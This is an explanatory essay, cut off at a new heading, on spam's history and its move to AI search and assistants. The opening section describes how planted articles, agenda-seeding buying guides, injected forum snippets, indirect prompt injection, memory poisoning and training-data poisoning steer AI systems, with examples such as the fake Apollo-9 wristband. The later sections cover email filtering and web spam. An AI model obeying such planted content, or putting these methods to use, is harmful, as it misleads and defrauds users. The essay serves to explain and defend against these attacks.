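# Spam and manipulated content aimed at AI search and AI assistants: its history and likely development

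## How an AI assistant takes in outside text

Spam is unsolicited or deceptive content that people distribute to win attention, money or influence that readers would not freely give. It appeared first in email and later in web search, and some spammers now write for AI assistants. An AI assistant answers a user's requests with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It often fetches web pages before it answers. In AI search, a language model reads the pages that a search engine has found and writes an answer. An AI agent is an assistant that also acts, for example by sending mail, buying goods or running commands. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) defines spam broadly enough to cover spam aimed at any of these systems, since it includes content that aims to steer "the behavior of humans or the system itself".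 When an assistant reads on a user's behalf, a spammer has to steer the assistant before reaching the user.

In March 2026, chatbots recommended the "Apollo 9", with its "black hole-level battery life", to people in China who asked which smart wristband to buy, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The wristband does not exist. The state broadcaster CCTV had asked an industry insider to promote it for a consumer-rights programme that aired on March 15. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that the insider used Liqing, a program sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* gives the fullest timetable. Liqing first published two articles through accounts that the operator had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the wristband by name, and the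 answer quoted the articles. Over the next three days he published 11 more, including fake expert reviews, industry rankings and user testimonials. Reports differ on when chatbots began to recommend the product to people who had not named it. China Daily reports that two models did so within hours, while China Media Project reports that several platforms did so three days later.

A search for "Apollo-9 wristband" can return only the planted articles, because nobody else has written about it. But sellers care about searches for good wristbands, where the planted articles have to compete with a great many pages about real ones.

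Journalists played the seller in this demonstration, but real sellers do the same with real products. *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (CleanTechnica, 2026) quotes a BBC report that describes a request for reviews of a brand of cannabis gummies. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, repeated the maker's false claim that the product was free from side effects.

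### From question to answer

Outsiders ordinarily don't influence the question a user asks. The model turns that question into search queries. A deep-research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report with sources, may produce dozens of queries, and different ones each time. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to three open-source agents of this kind (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). On average, the agents fetched between 6 and 28 different web addresses per question.

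Outsiders can't see the queries an agent writes, but they can influence them, because the agent writes its later queries after reading the first results. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an attack called *agenda seeding* that exploits this. The attacker publishes a buying guide whose conclusions agree with mainstream opinion, but which proposes a new measure for comparing products and claims that most reviews overlook it. On other pages, the attacker publishes material about that measure, on which the attacker's product leads. The attacker never calls the product the best overall, but hopes the agent will look up the measure on its own and use it in its conclusions.

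Next comes retrieval, the step in which a system selects outside documents and places them in the model's input. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, write the normal case as

$$M(Q \,\|\, S(Q)) = R$$

where $Q$ is the query, $S(Q)$ is what the search engine returns for it, $\|$ means that the system joins the two texts end to end, $M$ is the model and $R$ its answer. The attacker leaves $M$ and $Q$ alone, changes $S(Q)$ into $S'(Q)$, and so gets a different answer $R'$. This takes little money. The attacker whom Luo and colleagues have in mind can buy a domain, build a website, post on social media, and edit Wikipedia, where other editors will probably undo the change.

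User-generated content is text that members of the public can add to a site, such as social media posts, wiki edits, forum comments and reviews. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 17% to 23% of the addresses that the three systems fetched were on platforms for such content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. The systems also fetched the same pages for different questions, which helps an attacker more, because someone who adds a comment to such a page does not need to guess what users will ask. For each system, in at least 10 of 11 topics, at least one user-generated page turned up for two or more differently worded questions. OmniThink fetched one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic.

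These shares probably overstate the average, since the researchers chose topics on which community advice matters and manipulation might be profitable. They also vary by system. For the same questions, user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies selling them were planting posts for chatbots to pick up.

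Search engines rank what they find, and an assistant reads only the top results. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of changing pages or links so that a search engine ranks them higher. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing content so that AI-written answers cite or recommend it more often. A Chinese marketing specialist said in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that SEO competes for a position in the results, while GEO competes for presence in the answer. GEO providers in China test their work by asking the assistant before and after, and they consider the job done when the client's brand appears. GEO is not necessarily spam, since some of the features that make a generated answer more likely to cite a page, such as quotations and statistics, may also improve the page. It becomes spam when the product, the expert or the customer is invented.

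Ranking protects the user only where good pages exist to outrank the bad ones. A data void is a query on which little reliable material exists, so a few planted pages can dominate the results. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain exploited one by inventing a ranking of tech journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, with himself at the top. He reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that both ChatGPT and Google's AI then repeated the ranking to anyone who asked. Breaking news is another data void, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, because new material has not yet gathered the signals that would mark it as unreliable. Voids may become more common as people ask assistants longer and more specific questions. Google has said that about 15% of all searches in 2025 were new to it, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT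 And Gemini*, though a new query is not always a void.

Systems differ in how much of a page the model reads. Some first show it only titles, addresses and dates, and the model chooses which pages to open. Others pass along the extract of about 25 words that appears under each search result. Zhang and colleagues added 12 words praising an invented Mexican restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the extract from a thread on a food forum in Austin, Texas. They intercepted the search results on their own machines, so no false text went onto the live web. Co-STORM's report on the best Mexican food near Austin then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended". In a system that fetches the whole thread, the planted sentence competes with more text. Such a system may also cut long pages to fit a word limit, so text near the top is more likely to be kept, which gives an attacker a reason to buy votes that move a comment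 up.

The written answer also helps the attacker by rewording the advertisement. One anonymous line on a forum reached the user in the agent's own prose, with a citation, alongside real restaurants. Unlike a conventional advertisement, it was not marked as one, so the user would have to open the source and judge it to find out where the praise came from.

### Action and memory

So far the worst outcome has been bad advice that people acted on. Luo and colleagues report that in November 2024 a developer ran code that ChatGPT Search had written for him. The code led to a counterfeit site that took his private key, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and he lost about $2,500. He ran the code himself, but an agent with access to the wallet could have done it for him. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, which cites the Guardian, ChatGPT's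 shopping results led some users to copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a retailer that had stopped trading independently in January 2026. Buyers lost money and exposed their payment details. Researchers suspect that the fraudsters got the copies into the results by flooding the web with planted pages.

An assistant may also store what it has read. Within a single task, Co-STORM keeps a knowledge base of passages that its agents have cited. A planted passage cited in only one turn of the research can stay there and reach the final report. Many assistants also keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences. Memory poisoning is the planting of a false fact or preference in those notes. This appeals to spammers because the note remains even after a site owner deletes the planted page, and the assistant can draw on it in conversations that involve no search.

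### Training data, the earlier way in

All these steps happen after the developer has finished the model. Outsiders can also influence a model earlier, because developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. Data poisoning means planting text in that training data to change how the finished model behaves. Luo and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others that found this feasible at a practical cost, for instance by replacing the content at web addresses listed in a dataset.

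News reports often call the wristband case "data poisoning" too, which confuses training with retrieval. No company retrains a large model in two hours, so the first answer about the Apollo-9 must have come through retrieval. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that one should first ask whether a fault arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer. A planted page can work within hours and stops working when the search engine drops it. Planted training text has no effect until the next model appears, and deleting the source page after that does not remove it from the model.

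### Orders and false claims

The model's input is one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the fetched pages and any notes from memory. The model computes a continuation from the whole sequence. Developers put markers around fetched text and train models to disregard instructions inside it. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and training makes models tend to disregard those instructions without guaranteeing that they will. The model therefore has no reliable way to tell which source a piece of text came from.

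In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's. For example, a shop's page might include a line telling any AI system to leave the shop's competitors out of its comparison.

An attacker can also manipulate an assistant without giving it instructions. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary sellers who each offer an airline ticket for £100. One adds an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest fare may choose either seller, but if it chooses the second, it is doing exactly what its user asked. The only problem is that the promised refund may be a lie.

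Injected instructions and misleading content differ in how they affect the model, not in their grammar. The planted line about Sol Azteca told readers to "choose" the restaurant, but imperatives like that are common in ordinary reviews. An injected instruction diverts the model from the user's task, whether or not anything on the page is true, while misleading content leaves the task in place and corrupts the facts the model uses for it. The seeded buying guide is harder to classify because it gives no orders and every sentence about the product could be accurate. It belongs with misleading content because it changes what the agent treats as relevant.

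This difference determines which defences can help. A filter that looks for commands will not catch thirteen articles praising a wristband, because they contain no commands. Checking the wording does not help either, because a false refund offer reads just like an honest one. The agent has to run more searches to find evidence elsewhere. It also cannot refuse to be persuaded by anything it reads. As Schlichtkrull argues, openness to persuasion is part of what makes an agent useful, and if the refund is genuine, the user should want the ticket.

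He also tested how easily models pass such content on. In 60 invented scenarios, a search had returned a misleading document and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models had no way to check the document and included it in 62% to 98% of cases. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and saw each document in isolation, so the rates are a poor guide to the assistants people use now. The results still show that an attacker can succeed without giving the model any instructions.

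Most of the places where outsiders can write text that an AI assistant reads have an earlier counterpart in email or web search. The years in the table are Ferrara's dates for when each form of spam began.

| Entry point | What the attacker wants there | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The finished model repeats a claim without any search | Link farms, which spammers built in advance to distort the data behind search rankings |
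| Follow-up queries | The agent looks up a measure on which the seller leads | None close; web users chose their own search words |
| Search ranking | The planted page enters the model's input | Search engine spam (late 1990s) |
| Forums, wikis and reviews | A claim borrows the standing of a familiar site | Wiki spam (2001) and fake reviews (2005) |
| Orders in pages or mail that the model reads | The model works for the attacker instead of the user | Emails with embedded code |
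| Purchases and other actions | Money, card details or passwords | Phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender |
| Stored memory | A recommendation outlives the page it came from | A spammer's address on a recipient's list of approved senders |

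## Email spam, 1978 to 2024

In 1978 Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, sent the first recorded spam email, announcing a new system to over 400 users of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services in over 6,000 Usenet discussion groups at once, which helped popularise the word "spam". Both advertisers used their own names, so other users knew who was responsible. Ferrara reports that the law firm went out of business and Canter lost his licence to practise law.

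Later spammers hid their identities. In a 2004 talk, Richard Clayton (*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work*), a security researcher at Cambridge, listed the "ages" of spam by who sent it and how. The naive marketing staff came first, followed by people with throwaway dial-up accounts. Spammers then moved on to open relays (mail servers that forward mail for anyone), misconfigured home computers on broadband, and machines they had infected with malicious software.

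Blocklists drove much of this movement. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam, and a receiving mail server can refuse any connection from an address on it. List operators find many of these addresses with spamtraps, which are email accounts that nobody uses, so any mail they receive is almost certainly unsolicited. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that one such list held four to six million addresses at a time in 2008. It argues that blocklists forced spammers to send through machines with a clean record, and so led to the modern botnet, a large network of infected computers under one operator's control. Some mail servers also tried greylisting, in which the server rejects the first message from a doubtful source but accepts it on a second attempt, which spammers rarely made.

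### Rules written by hand

Other defences looked at the message itself. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to detect typical features of spam, and he explains in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) why he gave up. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each stricter rule raised the false positive rate, the share of legitimate items that a filter wrongly flags. Graham thought that for most users losing a real email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He also noticed that better filters make each false positive more dangerous, because people stop checking the spam folder.

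### Naive Bayes, worked through

Graham replaced the rules with counting. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each pile, including fragments of web code and of the technical headers. For each word $w$ he then computed the probability that a message containing it is spam:

$$p(w) = \frac{b/N_b}{b/N_b + 2g/N_g}$$

Here $b$ is the number of times the word occurs in spam, $g$ is the number of times it occurs in legitimate mail, and $N_b$ and $N_g$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages. The 2 deliberately biases the filter towards letting mail through. If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate messages, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.005, and $p(w)$ is 0.05 / 0.055, or about 0.91. A word that occurs only in spam gets 0.99, one that occurs only in legitimate mail gets 0.01, and one that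 occurs in neither gets 0.4.

When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

This calculation is easier to do by hand with odds. Each probability $p$ becomes $p/(1-p)$, and the odds of all fifteen words are multiplied together. This is Bayes' rule if we assume that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that words occur independently within each kind of mail. The independence assumption is false, since "money" and "back" tend to occur together, which is why people call the method naive.

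Graham gives the fifteen words from one unusual spam, which reads partly like a business letter.

| Word | Probability of spam | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | 0.99 each | 99 each |
| enter | 0.91 | 9.8 |
| quality | 0.89 | 8.3 |
| investment | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| valuable | 0.82 | 4.7 |
| very | 0.15 | 1/5.8 |
| organization | 0.12 | 1/7.0 |
| supported, people's | 0.09 each | 1/10.1 each |
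| sorry | 0.08 | 1/11.2 |
| standardization | 0.07 | 1/12.6 |
| shortest, mandatory | 0.05 each | 1/20.2 each |

The odds for the seven suspicious words multiply to about 2.2 billion to one in favour of spam, and those for the eight innocent words to about 237 million to one against. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 9.3 to one, so $P$ is 9.3 / 10.3, or 0.90. Graham's cutoff was 0.9, so the message only just goes into the spam folder.

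Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 on his own mail and flagged no legitimate messages. Researchers had tried the same idea in 1998 with weaker results. Graham notes in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the better of two early filters caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. His own figures come from a single mailbox, but he was arguing that each user should train a filter on their own mail. He received plenty of email containing the word "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam that did, so for him the word worked almost as a password, and no spammer could guess such words for millions of people.

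### Misspelling, padding and poisoning

Spammers had already learned to write "vi@gra" to get past lists of forbidden words. This tends to backfire against a filter that learns from examples, because legitimate mail never contains "vi@gra" and the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Similar tricks can still work, however. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes an earlier attack on neural-network classifiers that changes a few characters in the words that most affect the classification. The attack cut accuracy on one collection of email from 99% to 40%.

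Padding a message with innocent words is a more serious threat to a Bayesian filter. If the sender of the business-letter spam had added "perl" and "python", two programming languages that score 0.01 in Graham's mail, they would have pushed "valuable" and "very" out of the fifteen. The odds would have dropped from 9.3 to about 0.001, and the message would have reached the inbox. Graham reports one spam that got through this way by luck, because it mentioned programming tools and the surname of a friend.

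Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how hard it is for spammers to deliberately find words that help their messages pass a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter sets them by fitting the labels directly. Lowd and Meek set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes, and then tested how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

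Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Adding common English words helped spam get past the filters, but it generally took around a thousand or more. Words that were common in news articles and rare in spam did much better, and 112 of them were enough against naive Bayes. None of these methods required access to the filter. A spammer who could send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrived needed far fewer words: 29 against naive Bayes after about 62,000 test messages, and 9 against maximum entropy after about 69,000. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail but easier to get past, because it put a lot of weight on a small number of words. Whether 60,000 tests are worthwhile depends on how many mailboxes are behind the filter.

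Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Padding reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by between 63% and 87%, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by over 99%. After they retrained the filters on padded spam, both blocked about as much as before the attack. But they did not test another attack on the retrained filters, and they say they are assuming, and hoping, that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

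Attackers can also exploit retraining, since they send some of the training mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews two tests in which common words in spam lowered the share of flagged messages that were spam, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. The filters had begun to count ordinary words as signs of spam.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, turned this side effect into an attack on SpamBayes, a popular free filter. The attacker sends messages stuffed with tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and at the next retraining the filter counts each of those words as evidence of spam. In a test with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail once attack messages made up 1% of the training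 mail, or about 100 messages. A user in that position will probably switch the filter off, and then the advertisements get through. But at 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained over six times as many words as all the rest put together, so a simple limit on length would have caught this version.

A narrower attack, aimed at a particular email, is harder to catch. A company that wants a customer to miss a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues proposed adding each incoming message to a small training sample and checking whether the filter got worse before using the message for actual training. This test flagged every dictionary-stuffed message and no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted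 attack because the damage only shows on an email that has not arrived yet.

### Charging senders in computation

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. One solution he had in mind was to charge senders money or make them use computer time.

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle before sending each message. In hashcash, the best-known design, the sender runs the recipient's address, the date and a number through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. The recipient can check the answer with a single computation. A few seconds of work per message would hardly matter to a person writing to friends,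 but someone sending millions of messages would need many computers.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), the paper on which Clayton's talk drew, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost at most a dollar a day to run, and spammers charged around 0.005 cents per message, so they broke even at 20,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit a machine to about that number. But spammers could charge more. If three recipients in 100,000 bought something, an advertiser could pay 0.1 cents per message as long as each sale brought in $33, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents per message, and allowing the spammer a modest wage, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to hold each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

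An average computer sent about 60 messages a day, excluding mailing lists. Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles then known ran four times faster on some computers than on others. This reduced the margin between ordinary senders and spammers to a factor of about 8.

Spammers also didn't need to buy machines. Laurie and Clayton supposed that spammers controlled a million infected computers, a number in line with that year's virus outbreaks. Holding spam to 1% of legitimate mail would then take a limit of 250 messages a day per machine, with nearly six minutes of computation for each message. The margin falls to about 4, and the amount of mail real people send varies by more than that. In a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the limits would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending their normal mail. Because many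 people switched their computers on only to send mail, Laurie and Clayton also applied the limits hour by hour, which would have hindered 5% to 13% of customers.

The argument depends on estimates from 2004, and it might not apply to a scheme that required work only from unknown senders. CircleID describes one such proposal, by Camp and Liu, which bases the amount of work on the sender's reputation. CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the original idea unusable.

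Spam volume grew after Gates predicted that the problem would be solved in two years. Laurie and Clayton's sources implied about 47 billion spam messages a day in June 2004, or 65% of all email. By 2008, according to an estimate that Kanich and colleagues cite, the number was over 120 billion. Gates's prediction was closer to right if "solved" means that users rarely see spam, because the large mail providers became very good at hiding it.

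The law did not stop spam either. The main American statute, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect at the start of 2004. It lets companies send commercial email without asking first, but they must not fake the sender or mislead in the subject line. They must also include a postal address and a way to opt out, and stop within ten business days when a recipient objects. Someone running a botnet from abroad has little reason to comply, and Ferrara notes that spammers can move to countries with looser rules. Graham had already noticed that laws of this kind can help filters, because the legal small print that law-abiding bulk mailers add is easy to recognise.

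### When spam pays

Every defence so far works by changing some part of the spammer's accounts. Suppose a spammer sends $n$ messages, each with a probability $p$ of producing a sale (or whatever else the spammer wants), and earns $v$ from each success. Each message costs $c$ to send, and there are fixed costs $F$, such as software and web hosting, which stay the same however many messages go out. The campaign makes money when

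$$n \times p \times v > n \times c + F$$

The break-even condition is the point at which the two sides are equal. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$p \times v > c + \frac{F}{n}$$

and the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. A spammer who earns more per message than it costs to send one should therefore send as many as possible. If a filter halves $p$, the spammer can make up for it by doubling $n$, which may be part of the reason that volume grew as filters improved. This works only while $p \times v$ stays above $c$. Below that point each extra message adds to the loss. Nothing in the condition is peculiar to email, and it holds for text aimed at AI agents too, with other values.

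For years nobody outside the business knew $p$. Kanich and colleagues measured it in 2008 by joining a botnet called Storm. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the infected computers that sent the spam, and they altered some of the orders. The spam from those orders still went out, but its links led to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy that the researchers controlled. The copy could not take customers' details, and the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

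| Stage | Messages or people | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

So $p$ was about 0.08 per million. In 2002 Graham put the best response rate for spam at 15 per million, and Laurie and Clayton used 30 per million. Those figures were for other goods and came from press reports and guesswork, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of filters, though better filters would lower the response rate.

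Kanich's team put the average order at close to $100. Pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50% on the sales they brought in, so $v$ was about $50 at best, and the 28 sales would have earned about $1,400. Sending spam cost just under $80 per million messages. At that price the mailing would have cost almost $28,000, about twenty times what it would have earned. To break even, the spammer would have needed to pay $4 per million messages or earn about $1,000 on each sale.

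Twenty-eight is a small number, and chance alone could have made it anywhere from about 19 to 40, but even 40 would not close a twentyfold gap. The gap probably exists because Storm's operators sent their own spam through computers they had infected, and so paid far less than the market rate. They also used spam to infect more computers. In two other campaigns, which Kanich and colleagues tracked with a harmless stand-in for the virus, about 124 million messages persuaded 541 people to run the program. With the real virus, each success would have given the spammer another machine and lowered $c$ for the next campaign.

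The researchers had handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam* (2008) quotes estimates that the whole pharmacy campaign would bring in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million over a year, before the pharmacy took its share. The yearly figure is more than 365 times the daily one because it assumes that the campaign never pauses, whereas the daily figure averages in idle days. A blog post on the study, *value of spam* (2008), quotes the researchers' view that the profit margin "may be meager enough" to make spammers sensitive to the details of a campaign. If they are right, a defence that slightly cuts a campaign's income or raises its expenses could make it unprofitable.

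### The banks behind the pharmacies

Spammers who sell goods need a bank to collect the payments, and very few banks were willing to help. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in about three months of spam for drugs, fake watches and pirated software, identified the sales programmes behind the websites, and bought goods from them. The card payment records showed which banks the sellers used. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

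The banks were a far better target than the websites. A spammer can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but opening a merchant account takes paperwork and a bank willing to overlook the business. Losing the bank reduces $v$ in the condition to zero for every message already sent, however well the spam got past the filters.

Some brand owners tried this by placing test orders, identifying the bank and complaining to the card networks, which can fine a bank for serving sellers of counterfeits. *Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) found that banks then closed accounts and some sales programmes shut down. Other programmes moved to new banks and began to screen customers to keep out investigators, which also lost them real buyers. The pressure lasts only as long as somebody keeps placing test orders and complaining. It also does nothing about spam that earns money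 without a card payment to the sender, such as messages that steal passwords or install viruses.

### Proving who sent a message

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a fraudster can pose as a bank. Three standards now deal with this using records that the owner of a domain (the part of the address after the @) publishes in the internet's public directory of names.

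| Standard | What the domain's owner publishes | What a pass proves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | A list of servers allowed to send its mail | An allowed server sent the message | The check covers a hidden return address, and the "From" line may differ |
| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | A public key that matches a secret one | The domain signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since | The signing domain may have nothing to do with the "From" line |
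| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | A request to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails | The domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | Whether the sender is honest |

The last row matters most. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like a bank's, set up all three records correctly and pass every check. A spammer who breaks into a real person's account also passes, and so does an email written to hijack an AI assistant. Authentication ties each message to a domain, so the domain can earn a good or bad reputation. Without it, a filter that learned to distrust a domain would punish the owner for other people's forgeries. Spammers whose domains earn a bad reputation have to keep buying new ones with no history.

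For years senders could choose whether to authenticate their mail. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders. Under Google's rules, anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must use both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record. The record can be set to request no action against mail that fails. Marketing messages need a one-click unsubscribe button, and senders must honour requests within two days. Senders must also keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3%. This limit goes further than CAN-SPAM because it makes delivery depend on recipients' judgement, even when the sender has broken no law. Google later reported that Gmail had received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Some of that drop must come from honest companies setting up their records, so it does not measure a fall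 in spam.

The security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of the world's email in 2024 as spam. The 65% figure for June 2004 came from another company with its own way of counting, so the true decline could be larger or smaller. Google and Yahoo each claim to catch 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Hotoğlu and colleagues. Cisco advertises the same rate for its email filter, with fewer than one false positive in a million. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. The nearest thing to an independent test dates from 2008, when Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet send its pharmacy spam to accounts they had opened for the purpose. About 7 messages in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their own university let through 131 in 100,000. The test used only crude mass mail from one botnet, so it is weak evidence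 of how well filters catch a fraudulent message written for one person.

If 47% of a provider's incoming mail is spam and its filter catches 99.9% of that, users get about 0.9 spam messages for every 1,000 legitimate ones. In 2004, the best commercial filters let through about 60 per 1,000. That year, Laurie and Clayton named two goals that might justify rebuilding the email system, the more ambitious of which was one per 1,000.

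## Web search spam, 1994 to 2024

Unlike email spammers, who send messages to people who never asked for them, web spammers have to appear near the top of the results when people search. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) cites a study in which about 80% of searchers looked at no more than the first three pages of results. A seller ranked below that misses most searchers, so a higher position is worth money even if the page is no better.

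### Ranking pages by their words

In 1994 the World Wide Web Worm, one of the first search engines, covered about 110,000 pages and received about 1,500 queries a day. By late 1997 the largest engines claimed to cover up to 100 million documents. They coped badly with this growth, according to Brin and Page (1998) in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, the paper that introduced Google. The engines mostly matched the words in a query to the words on pages. One major engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks", because such a short page closely resembles the query. Only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own search page in the first ten results for its own name.

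Word matching was also easy to cheat, since the owner of a page writes its words. In keyword stuffing, the owner fills a page with popular search terms, whether or not they relate to its subject. Ntoulas and colleagues found pages stuffed with run-together words such as "freepictures", which match searches by people who forget the space.

Pages stuffed with keywords look odd to visitors, so many spammers hid the extra words. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords to its home page in an invisible colour. The search engine still reads the words and lists the site for unrelated searches. Google's spam policies list several ways to do this, including white text on a white background and letters of size zero. Engines cannot ban all hidden text, because some of it is honest, such as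 descriptions for the screen readers that blind people use. The trick has lasted longer than the engines it was meant for, and *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) notes that white-on-white text now turns up in a US court filing.

Doorway pages are large sets of near-identical pages that each target one narrow search and send visitors to the same destination. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe thousands of web addresses that spelled out searches for particular camera cases and all led to one machine. The spammer put search terms in the addresses because many engines gave them more weight there than in ordinary text.

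Cloaking means sending a search engine's crawler, the program that automatically downloads pages, a different page from the one people see. A web server that recognises the crawler can send it a page about travel and send everyone else a page about discount drugs. The engine can detect this by comparing its own copy with what visitors see. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) describes a patented method in which a browser toolbar reports a signature of each page the user views. The method may wrongly flag pages that change quickly, such as news sites. Ntoulas and colleagues add that some sites harmlessly send crawlers a version without formatting to save bandwidth.

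These tactics cost almost nothing, because the spammer controls everything the engine measures.

### PageRank on four pages

Brin and Page used evidence that a page's owner does not write: the links that other people make to it. Their PageRank algorithm gives each page a score that depends on the scores of the pages linking to it:

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

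Here $T_1$ to $T_n$ are the pages that link to page $A$, $C(T)$ is the number of links on page $T$, and $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85. A page divides what it passes on equally among its links, so the more links it has, the less each one counts. Brin and Page imagine a person who clicks links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. The score reflects how often this person would arrive at $A$. Later papers divide the first term by the number of pages on the web, which rescales the scores but doesn't change their order.

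Take a web of four pages. Page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to page 3, page 3 links to pages 2 and 4, and page 4 links to nothing. Nobody links to page 1, so it gets only the fixed part of the formula, 0.15. For the others,

$$PR(2) = 0.15 + 0.85\left(0.15 + \tfrac{PR(3)}{2}\right)$$

$$PR(3) = 0.15 + 0.85 \times PR(2)$$

$$PR(4) = 0.15 + 0.85 \times \tfrac{PR(3)}{2}$$

The first two equations depend on each other, so we substitute one into the other. A search engine with millions of pages instead starts from a guess and recalculates until the scores settle. The scores here are 0.53 for page 2, 0.60 for page 3 and 0.41 for page 4. Page 3 ranks above page 2, even though it has one incoming link and page 2 has two, because its one link carries all of page 2's vote.

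### Adding a link farm

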